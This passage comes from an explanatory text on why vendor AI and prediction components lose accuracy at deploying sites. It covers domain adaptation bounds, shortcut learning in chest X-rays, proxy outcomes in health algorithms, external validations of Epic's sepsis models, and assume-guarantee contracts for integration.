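εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error at the deployer's site is at most the error on the vendor's data, plus a measure of how much the two sets of inputs differ, plus a term for how much the right answers conflict between them.

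d(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models of the same general kind as h, between how often the two models disagree on the vendor's inputs and how often they disagree on the deployer's. An advantage of this measure is that it requires only inputs, not correct answers. In practice, a closely related measure can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the vendor's inputs from the deployer's. If the classifier does no better than guessing, models of that kind can't reliably distinguish the two sets.

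The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two places that any single model of this kind could achieve. If two people receive identical email but label 20% of the messages differently, one as spam and the other as not spam, d(S, T) is zero because the inputs match. But any filter must be wrong about each disputed message for one of the two people, so λ is at least 0.2.

The theorem stops being useful to most deployers here, because estimating λ takes correct answers from both places, and a deployer with enough correct answers of its own could measure the component's error directly. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. That is reasonable for spam, since most people agree about most of it, but much less safe for a hospital with its own way of recording pneumonia.

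The theorem also gives only a ceiling. Two sets of inputs can look very different while the component does equally well on both. And because a deployer has to estimate d(S, T) from samples, the full theorem adds another term:

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

In this bound, m is the number of inputs from each place, 1 − δ is the desired confidence, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has a VC dimension of about 1,000. With 10,000 inputs from each place and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 5.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than this classifier.

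The theory is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for calculating what will. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to combine a lot of source data with a few labelled cases from the target. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, a well-chosen mixture did better than either set alone or a mixture that counted every case equally. So even a vendor with a lot of data can benefit from a few labelled cases from the place of use.

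### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model can do well in testing by relying on something that accompanies the right answer in the test data but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A 2018 study remains one of the clearest demonstrations, although its networks are small by current standards.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

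The network scored 0.931 on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It did better on the combined set because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's. If you pick a random pneumonia X-ray and a random clear one from the combined set, the pneumonia case probably comes from Mount Sinai and the clear one from NIH, so recognising the hospital is often enough to put the two in the right order. To confirm this, Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate, which scored 0.861.

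A network trained only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token, since on average nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

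To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was causing the problem, Zech and colleagues built several training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
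| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A vendor choosing among these three models by their scores on held-out data would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

Training a model at the hospital that will use it doesn't necessarily help. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored in the archive with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through images by hand.

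The study's AUROCs for Indiana are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from Mount Sinai's labels, which counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Performance was clearly worse at an outside hospital in only three of five comparisons, and the two networks that had each trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they trained.

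Some shortcuts work at every hospital, which makes them harder to catch. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that had learned to find tubes could pass tests at many hospitals. It would then miss the patients who need the diagnosis, those who have just arrived in the emergency department and haven't been treated yet. A test at a new site exposes this only if the test patients are at the same stage of care as the patients the deployer will use the component on.

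### New devices, new people and three years

Many developers test a model by randomly setting aside part of one dataset. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the same artefact can then appear in both parts, so a model that relies on it still passes. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much such a test can overstate a model's performance.

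Platte and colleagues' models work out where a person is in an underground mine, where satellite navigation doesn't reach. Ore in the rock slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, so a smartphone carried through the tunnels records a pattern that differs from place to place. In a historic silver mine in Germany, the models had to distinguish 95 classes, most of them a 25-metre stretch of tunnel combined with a walking direction. The researchers scored the models by positive predictive value (PPV), averaged over the classes. They trained 112 versions of the model, each with three different ways of setting aside test data.

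| Test data | Median PPV |
|---|---|
| A random part of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| Recordings from a phone absent from the training data | 0.797 |
| Recordings by a person absent from the training data, on a phone also absent from it | 0.532 |

The random test was so easy largely because the models work on short, overlapping windows of each recording. In the most extreme setting, neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their data, so nearly every test window had a near-copy in the training set. The pattern was the same at a second mine, where the best model scored 0.999 on the random test, 0.826 with a new phone and 0.611 with a new person.

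The random test was also a poor guide for choosing a version. After Platte and colleagues excluded the versions with an input that hardly worked, a version's rank on the random test had almost no relation to its rank with a new phone or a new person. Adding data on how the phone was tilted usually raised the random-test score but lowered the score with a new phone. Tilt was probably a shortcut, since it partly reflects how one person held one phone on one walk.

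Thirty-four months later, the researchers retested the same models in the silver mine without retraining them. They used a phone released after the models were trained, carried by someone who had contributed no training data. For the best type of input, the median PPV with a new person had been 0.656 in the original recordings. It was now 0.187, counted over all 95 classes.

About half of that loss arose because the team could reach only 42 of the 95 classes, and the other 53 automatically scored zero. On those 42, the median PPV was 0.422, compared with 0.024 for random guessing. A real change in the magnetic signal can explain at most 23 points of the loss, and some of those probably come from the new phone or from location markers that the team had to reconstruct from old plans. A careless retest can therefore exaggerate a decline, much as a random split exaggerates the original performance.

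The numbers for new people come from only two people in each mine, so they show that a change of person can matter a great deal, but not how much it typically matters. The later test had only two walks. Magnetic navigation is also unusually hard, because the signal is about as small as the phone's measurement error.

Losses have been smaller in medical imaging. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained four types of network to find tumour tissue in microscope slides from four hospitals and tested them at a fifth, which prepared its slides differently. AUROC fell by 7% on average. Retraining the networks on slides artificially varied to imitate differences in staining recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy.

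A smaller average loss can still matter to patients. Kuhn and Buettner also examined a well-known model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Modest changes in the brightness of the photographs lowered its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, so the share of melanomas it missed rose from 41% to 53%.

Some models perform fairly well outside the hospitals where they were trained. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of eye-disease detection in retinal photographs, in which AUROC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. Even the lowest figure is respectable, but a hospital would still want to know where in that range its own result would fall.

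### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A component may predict only a stand-in, or proxy, for what the deployer wants, like the hiring model that predicts how long people stay in a job. An influential example is the commercial algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

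Cost can be a misleading proxy for illness, even though sicker people generally need more care and insurers already record costs. The United States health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

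Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. On average, the Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more. They also had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

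The researchers simulated the effect on who got help by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This problem did not require any shift between the vendor's data and the hospital's. Reweighting would not have revealed it, and neither would a local test that compared predicted costs with actual costs. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with patients' health, measured from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, rather than with costs. A simpler first step for a deployer is to ask the vendor exactly which recorded quantity the component predicts. The same question applies to a sepsis model that learned from billing codes.

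### Does broader training remove the problem?

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are trained on much more varied data than a network trained on X-rays from two hospitals. That variety should help most when a narrow model's training data included nothing like the deployer's cases.

Work by Kuhn and Buettner from 2025 offers some evidence that a general-purpose model can use broad knowledge to anticipate problems in a setting that a specialised model's training data did not cover. Their auditing tool runs on a large language model. When they told it that rural clinics would use a melanoma model with smartphone cameras, it listed uneven lighting, variable zoom, image compression and cluttered backgrounds as likely problems. The melanoma model's AUROC did fall by more than 15% on a separate set of photographs with many of these features. However, Kuhn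 and Buettner had given the tool a catalogue of possible shifts to choose from, and they were evaluating their own tool.

Training a detector on more kinds of data can make it less accurate on one of them. Sivesind and Winje trained one detector on both Wikipedia and research abstracts, and another only on abstracts. The mixed detector had an almost perfect F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV) of 0.997 on Wikipedia, but on abstracts it scored 0.829, compared with 0.982 for the abstracts-only detector. The mixed detector was trained on half as many abstracts, so the breadth of its training data may not be the only reason for its lower score. These are also small models from 2023, and a much larger one might not face the same trade-off.

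The more text a model has been trained on, the harder it is to find a public test that is new to it, as 2026 evidence of leaked answers to SWE-bench Verified showed. Reweighting can't fix this because it uses the inflated results as they are. Neither the melanoma audit nor the leaked benchmark shows how much accuracy a general-purpose model loses when it is used at a new site, which is what a deployer would want to know.

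Broader training data alone can't solve concept shift. A filter can't learn from other people's emails that this user is a pharmacist, no matter how many it is trained on. But with a general-purpose model, the user can include that fact in the input, and an instruction such as "I buy medicines for a pharmacy" may be enough to change how the model sorts the mail. A hospital can likewise describe its patients and define what it counts as pneumonia.

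This works only for differences the deployer knows about. Nobody could have warned a model about the reversed colours in X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department until someone had looked through the images and noticed.

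## One vendor's prediction models tested at the hospitals that use them

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of American hospitals and supplies prediction models that run inside it. Researchers at some of those hospitals tested the models on their own patients and found that some of Epic's figures for the models' performance were far too high, while others were about right.

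Epic's best-known model predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and clinicians miss cases. Version 1, released in 2018, uses each patient's record to calculate a new score every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or visits). Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

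### The 2021 Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of version 1 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The test used records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 (7%) of those stays involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, halfway between guessing (0.5) and the bottom of Epic's range.

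At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. These are the patients an alert could have helped most. The researchers took the number as a sign that the model added little to what clinicians already did, since the hospital would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays for each such patient. Epic cited the same 183 as patients the hospital might otherwise have missed.

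Epic also objected to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, it argued that hospitals should tune the model before using it. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about the 12%, but a higher threshold could only have lowered the 33% sensitivity, and it wouldn't have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

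### What counted as sepsis, and when it began

Karandeep Singh, the study's corresponding author, thought Epic's analysis was sound on its own terms. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan team had defined the outcome differently. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, the US public health agency, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered billing codes too imprecise to use alone, partly because hospitals bill differently.

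The following year, Epic similarly told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no single, universally accepted definition, and that the current international one, Sepsis-3, did not exist when Epic developed version 1 of its algorithm. Epic adopted Sepsis-3 for version 2.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study that fits this explanation. Cull and colleagues tested version 1 against diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. So a hospital that defined sepsis by its diagnosis codes might have confirmed the vendor's figure and still had a model that was little help at the bedside.

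One reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the model's score goes up. If the hospital later bills for sepsis, the data show that the model ranked the patient correctly, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

An invented example shows how much this can inflate an AUROC. Suppose a program checks only whether anyone has ordered antibiotics, and 90% of patients with sepsis have an order, compared with 20% of other patients. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%, or 0.85. That is higher than Epic's figure for version 1, even though doctors would learn nothing new from the program.

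A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adult patients, measured how timing affected version 1's performance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUROC fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Dutta and colleagues quote a figure of 0.47 from the same study for predictions made before treatment began. The researchers suspected that the model was partly picking up clinicians' own suspicions.

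### The same model at nine hospitals

Version 1's performance also varied within a single hospital network. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a study of more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, and 0.72 at a hospital where 4% of encounters involved sepsis.

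A likely reason is that very sick patients have abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish those with sepsis from those without it. Version 1 was least accurate at the hospitals with the most sepsis.

### How Epic's other models compared

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) gathered 22 outside tests of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients in total. They pooled the AUROCs for each model that had more than one study.

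| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Lowest and highest outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | |

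For three models (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care), the pooled result was lower than Epic's, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The missed-appointments model had a 15-point gap too, but Epic hadn't published a confidence interval to compare.

The three shortfalls differ in seriousness. The readmission model fell only three points short, and its lowest result came from an unusual group, 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients. The third, of 215,731 older adults, found 0.82, which is still well below 0.89, but about half of the 13-point gap seems to come from who was in the studies. The pooled sepsis figure comes from 11 sites, of which nine are from the one hospital network and the other two are both Michigan.

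The deterioration index predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 542,983 encounters and found that it performed as well as Epic said. Singh's group had tested the index years earlier and also found it as effective as Epic claimed, according to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021). One reason may be that hospitals record deaths and transfers with much less ambiguity than sepsis, but that can't be the full explanation, because the end-of-life index also predicts death and fell well short.

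Even an accurate average of a model's performance across hospitals is a poor predictor of its performance at one hospital. At seven hospitals that tested the deterioration index on surgical patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For each of the five models with several studies, Patel and colleagues estimated that at least 93% of the variation between results was not due to chance. A model with a good AUROC can still produce many false alarms. In the surgical study, a threshold of 41 gave a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 6%.

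### Version 2

Epic began work on version 2 of the sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Version 2 is a more flexible kind of model than version 1, and a hospital can adjust its parameters using data from the hospital's own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it first. Andrew Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 study that criticized the model, so the team had no obvious reason to favor Epic. They defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection (shown by orders for cultures and antibiotics) and new organ damage. To compare the sites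 fairly, they used the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Prevalence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time, the measured results were close to Epic's figure. The company had told the researchers to expect an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan's was just below that range, Oregon's was within it, and the other two sites' were higher. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's own figure for PPV at 60% sensitivity as 14% to 20%, which is also close to what the four sites measured.

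Version 2 also did better than version 1 on the same patients at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), version 2's AUROC fell by only about two points, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less than version 1 on clinicians' suspicions.

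MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four sites but a lower PPV than Oregon, because Oregon had more than three times the prevalence. A buyer who compared the two sites by AUROC alone would wrongly expect alerts to be more reliable at MetroHealth.

### Copying another hospital's threshold

The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that installs version 2 might well ask a neighbour what threshold it uses, but the same threshold could catch a different share of cases at its own site.

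At Michigan's threshold of 14, the model catches 807 of the 1,345 sepsis cases counted there. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would also miss every patient whose highest score before the onset of sepsis was between 14 and 36. If those patients were half of the 807, sensitivity would drop to about 30%. Staff would mostly notice fewer alerts and might think the model had improved.

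If Emory lowered its alert threshold from 37 to Michigan's 14, it would catch more than 60% of its sepsis cases but raise many more false alarms. At 37, the model wrongly flags about 6% of Emory's 52,540 encounters without sepsis, or roughly 3,150. If that share rose to Michigan's 17%, the model would wrongly flag about 8,900 over the two months of the study.

This happens because the score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and each hospital that tunes the model changes what its scores mean. Tuning isn't the only cause. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that both used a threshold of 45 for the end-of-life index. Sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% among patients with advanced cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among older adults in general.

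The same threshold can give different results even at one hospital. The two Michigan studies of version 1 both used a threshold of 6 and found almost the same AUROC (0.63 and 0.62), but the PPV was 12% in the first and 8% in the second. The studies covered different sets of patients and defined sepsis differently, and the recorded prevalence was 6.6% in the first and 4.9% in the second.

### Counting patients or counting scores

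Version 2's PPV at the four sites was 13% to 26%, but Wong and colleagues also report a PPV of 2% to 4% at the same thresholds. In the first calculation, each encounter counts once, and the model is right if the patient's score crosses the threshold and sepsis follows later in the stay. In the second, every score counts separately, and a score above the threshold is right only if sepsis begins within four hours.

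Suppose the model flags five patients, and each one's score stays above the threshold for 24 hours. One of them then develops sepsis, and the other four never do. The PPV counted by patient is 20%, because one flag in five is right. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so there are 96 scores per patient, or 480 in all. Only the 16 scores from the four hours before the sepsis began count as right, so the PPV counted by score is 16/480, or 3.3%.

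The lower figure understates performance in one respect, because it counts a warning given ten hours ahead as a false alarm, although such early warnings may be the most useful. The higher figure overstates performance in another, because it leaves out how often staff would have to respond if the system kept alerting them. A hospital that uses the scores to make a daily list of patients to watch needs the count by patient. If the scores trigger a pop-up that asks a nurse to act now, the count by score is closer to what the nurse will see. Over a 12-hour window, staff at the four sites would have had to look into 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came before sepsis.

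The choice also affected an earlier test of version 1, at two emergency departments in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 7,183 encounters with an alert. The PPV was 7.6% if sepsis had to begin within six hours of the alert, and 31.4% if it could occur at any time during the stay. The higher figure counts alerts that came too late as correct. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, about half of the alerts came after sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

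*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger contrast for version 2, which the team tested without tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when measured by patient but 0.62 when measured by individual prediction. The PPV was 14.5% by patient and 4% by prediction, and the latter means 24 false alerts for every true one.

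Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count by patient is biased, as well as different from the count by prediction. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier alerts. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The count by prediction also involves arbitrary choices, such as the length of the window, and Tuttle and colleagues don't claim that it settles the matter.

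### The patients left out

Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the hospital has a result from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the hour before a result was available, which removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

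The 60% sensitivity therefore applies only to the cases that remained. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining 69.9% is 42% of all cases. At Emory, the same calculation gives 54%.

Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that the staff needed no alert, so it would be unfair to count all of them against the model. But a hospital that planned its staffing on the assumption that the model would catch 60% of sepsis would find that it caught less. The shortfall would be smaller where the laboratory is faster, such as in an emergency department that gets blood results within the hour.

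### Three definitions, one set of scores

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 earlier encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They then ran it there silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians, for almost six months in 2024. They judged its scores for 198,494 encounters against each of three official definitions of sepsis.

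| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Sepsis-3 counted more than twice as many sepsis cases at the hospitals as SEP-1 did. AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more patients as cases. A vendor could report either as its main result. No threshold brought the PPV above 50% under any of the definitions.

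The choice of patients also affects the AUROC. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis under Sepsis-3. A model can easily rank these people below patients with sepsis, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A hospital that wants the model for its wards should ask for the AUROC among admitted patients.

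Timing still had some effect in this version. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. It did not fall when they kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Another measure of accuracy improved under the lactate restriction, so part of the drop may come from a different mix of patients.

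### How much local tuning helps

Patel and colleagues recommend tuning models to each hospital, and there is good reason to expect this to work. A tuned model can learn local habits of testing and recording, including concept shift, which reweighting the vendor's results can't correct. Version 2, which hospitals tune, has done much better in outside tests than version 1, which was the same everywhere.

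Those tests don't show how much of the improvement came from tuning. Version 2 is also a more flexible model, and Epic developed it with Sepsis-3, the same definition of sepsis the researchers used to test it. Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy for comparison. Tuttle and colleagues tested one, and its AUROC of 0.86 by patient was within the range of the four tuned sites. Its AUROC by prediction, 0.62, was much lower than the 0.84 at Mass General Brigham over a similar eight-hour window. But Tuttle and colleagues left out the first two hours of each stay and then calculated a separate AUROC for each hour, which probably made the task harder. Running tuned and untuned copies on the same patients would show how much tuning helps.

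Tuning also can't correct errors in the training data. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is recorded as not having it. If a hospital often misses a certain kind of case, a model tuned on its records will learn to miss that kind too, and a test on the same records won't reveal the problem.

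### Accuracy and patient benefit

All of these studies measure how well the scores match recorded sepsis, not whether patients do better when clinicians see the scores. The most direct evidence on patient outcomes comes from a randomised trial of an Epic sepsis warning at MetroHealth in 2019, three years before version 2 came out. The trial randomly assigned patients flagged in the emergency department to have their alerts either shown to doctors and pharmacists or silenced. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports 285 patients with visible alerts and 313 with silenced ones. Patients with visible alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

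A model with unimpressive accuracy may still help patients if the hospital responds to it well. MetroHealth's trial tested the alert together with a team that included pharmacists, so a hospital that installed only the alert might not get the same benefit. The trial was also small and took place at one hospital. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, it ended early because the results were good. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the benefit.

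The same article cites customer reports of a 20.6% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Cull and colleagues, who had found the AUROC of 0.83, also reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons like this one can mislead, because a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis also records more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases in one year and 20 patients die. The next year it records 50 extra mild cases, and again 20 patients die. The odds of death have fallen from 20/80 to 20/130, a drop of 38%, although the hospital has not prevented any deaths.

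The version 2 studies at the four health systems and at Mass General Brigham measured only accuracy, and both teams call for research on patient outcomes. By August 2025, version 2 was in use at 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

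## How connecting a sound component to a system can break it

A bad connection to the rest of the system can cause an integration failure even when a component suits the deployer's cases, outcome definition and threshold. The hospitals that tested Epic's models ran them inside Epic's own record software, which probably reduces this risk. But many deployers run one company's model on another company's software and feed it data from databases that neither company has seen.

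### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers describe the problem with an assume-guarantee contract. This is a pair (A, G), where A states what the component needs from everything around it, and G states what the component delivers when A holds. In the notation of *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), a component M satisfies its contract when

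M ∩ A ⊆ G

Each letter stands for a set of possible behaviours. M ∩ A is everything the component might do while its surroundings meet the assumptions, and G must allow all of it. The formula doesn't limit what the component does when A fails. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) makes this explicit by counting a contract as satisfied in every state the assumption excludes, so a component can produce nonsense there without breaching its contract.

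Under the contract, the vendor has to show that the guarantees G follow from the assumptions A. Whoever connects the component to the system, often the deployer or a contractor, is the integrator and has to establish that A is true. This can take a long time because A describes the component's environment, which *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) defines as everything outside the component, including all the other components. For a hospital model, A covers the patients, the database that supplies the blood results and the program that displays the score.

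*A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) cites work on assume-guarantee contracts going back to 1995. These contracts let engineers analyse each part of a system separately and then combine the results. Suppose a transcription program guarantees that at most 2% of its words are wrong, and a program that summarises the transcripts assumes at most 5%. The guarantee satisfies the assumption. But if the second program also needs punctuation and the first doesn't produce any, the pair may fail however accurate each program is. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) is about calculating a contract for a whole system from the contracts of its parts.

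AI components are harder to fit into this scheme than most software. No vendor can guarantee a correct answer in every case, so the guarantee G has to be a rate, such as "flags at least 90% of true cases". The 2017 paper extends contracts to probabilistic guarantees like this. But the rate depends on the mix of cases, so the assumption A has to describe that mix, which is much harder to specify than a voltage or a file format.

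### Car parts developed without a car

Chip makers sell the same microcontroller to many carmakers, often without knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, formally provides for this with the "safety element out of context". Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual, defines it as a safety-related element that the supplier has not developed for a specific vehicle system.

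The supplier imagines a plausible car, lists its assumptions about that car, and shows that the part is safe if those assumptions are true. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) separates assumptions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions about the environment, such as interfaces, electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The supplier then gives the carmaker a safety manual with instructions for installing, configuring and testing the part. Microchip requires integrators to meet every assumption of use it lists.

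Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* gives the integrator four jobs:

1. Check that the supplier's assumptions match the real system.
2. Check that the part's specification matches what the car needs.
3. Verify that the part runs correctly on the real hardware.
4. Run integration tests with the part in its real surroundings.

An integrator can do much of the first two jobs on paper, but the others need the actual system. The supplier's package should also include tests that show whether the software behaves the same after integration as it did during development. A buyer of an AI component could reasonably ask for both a written list of assumptions and tests to rerun after installation. However, the list will contain only the assumptions that the supplier has noticed.

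### Where the assumptions fail

Five kinds of assumption cause much of the trouble. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of assumption | What a hospital component might assume | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input format and units | Weights are in kilograms | The hospital records pounds |
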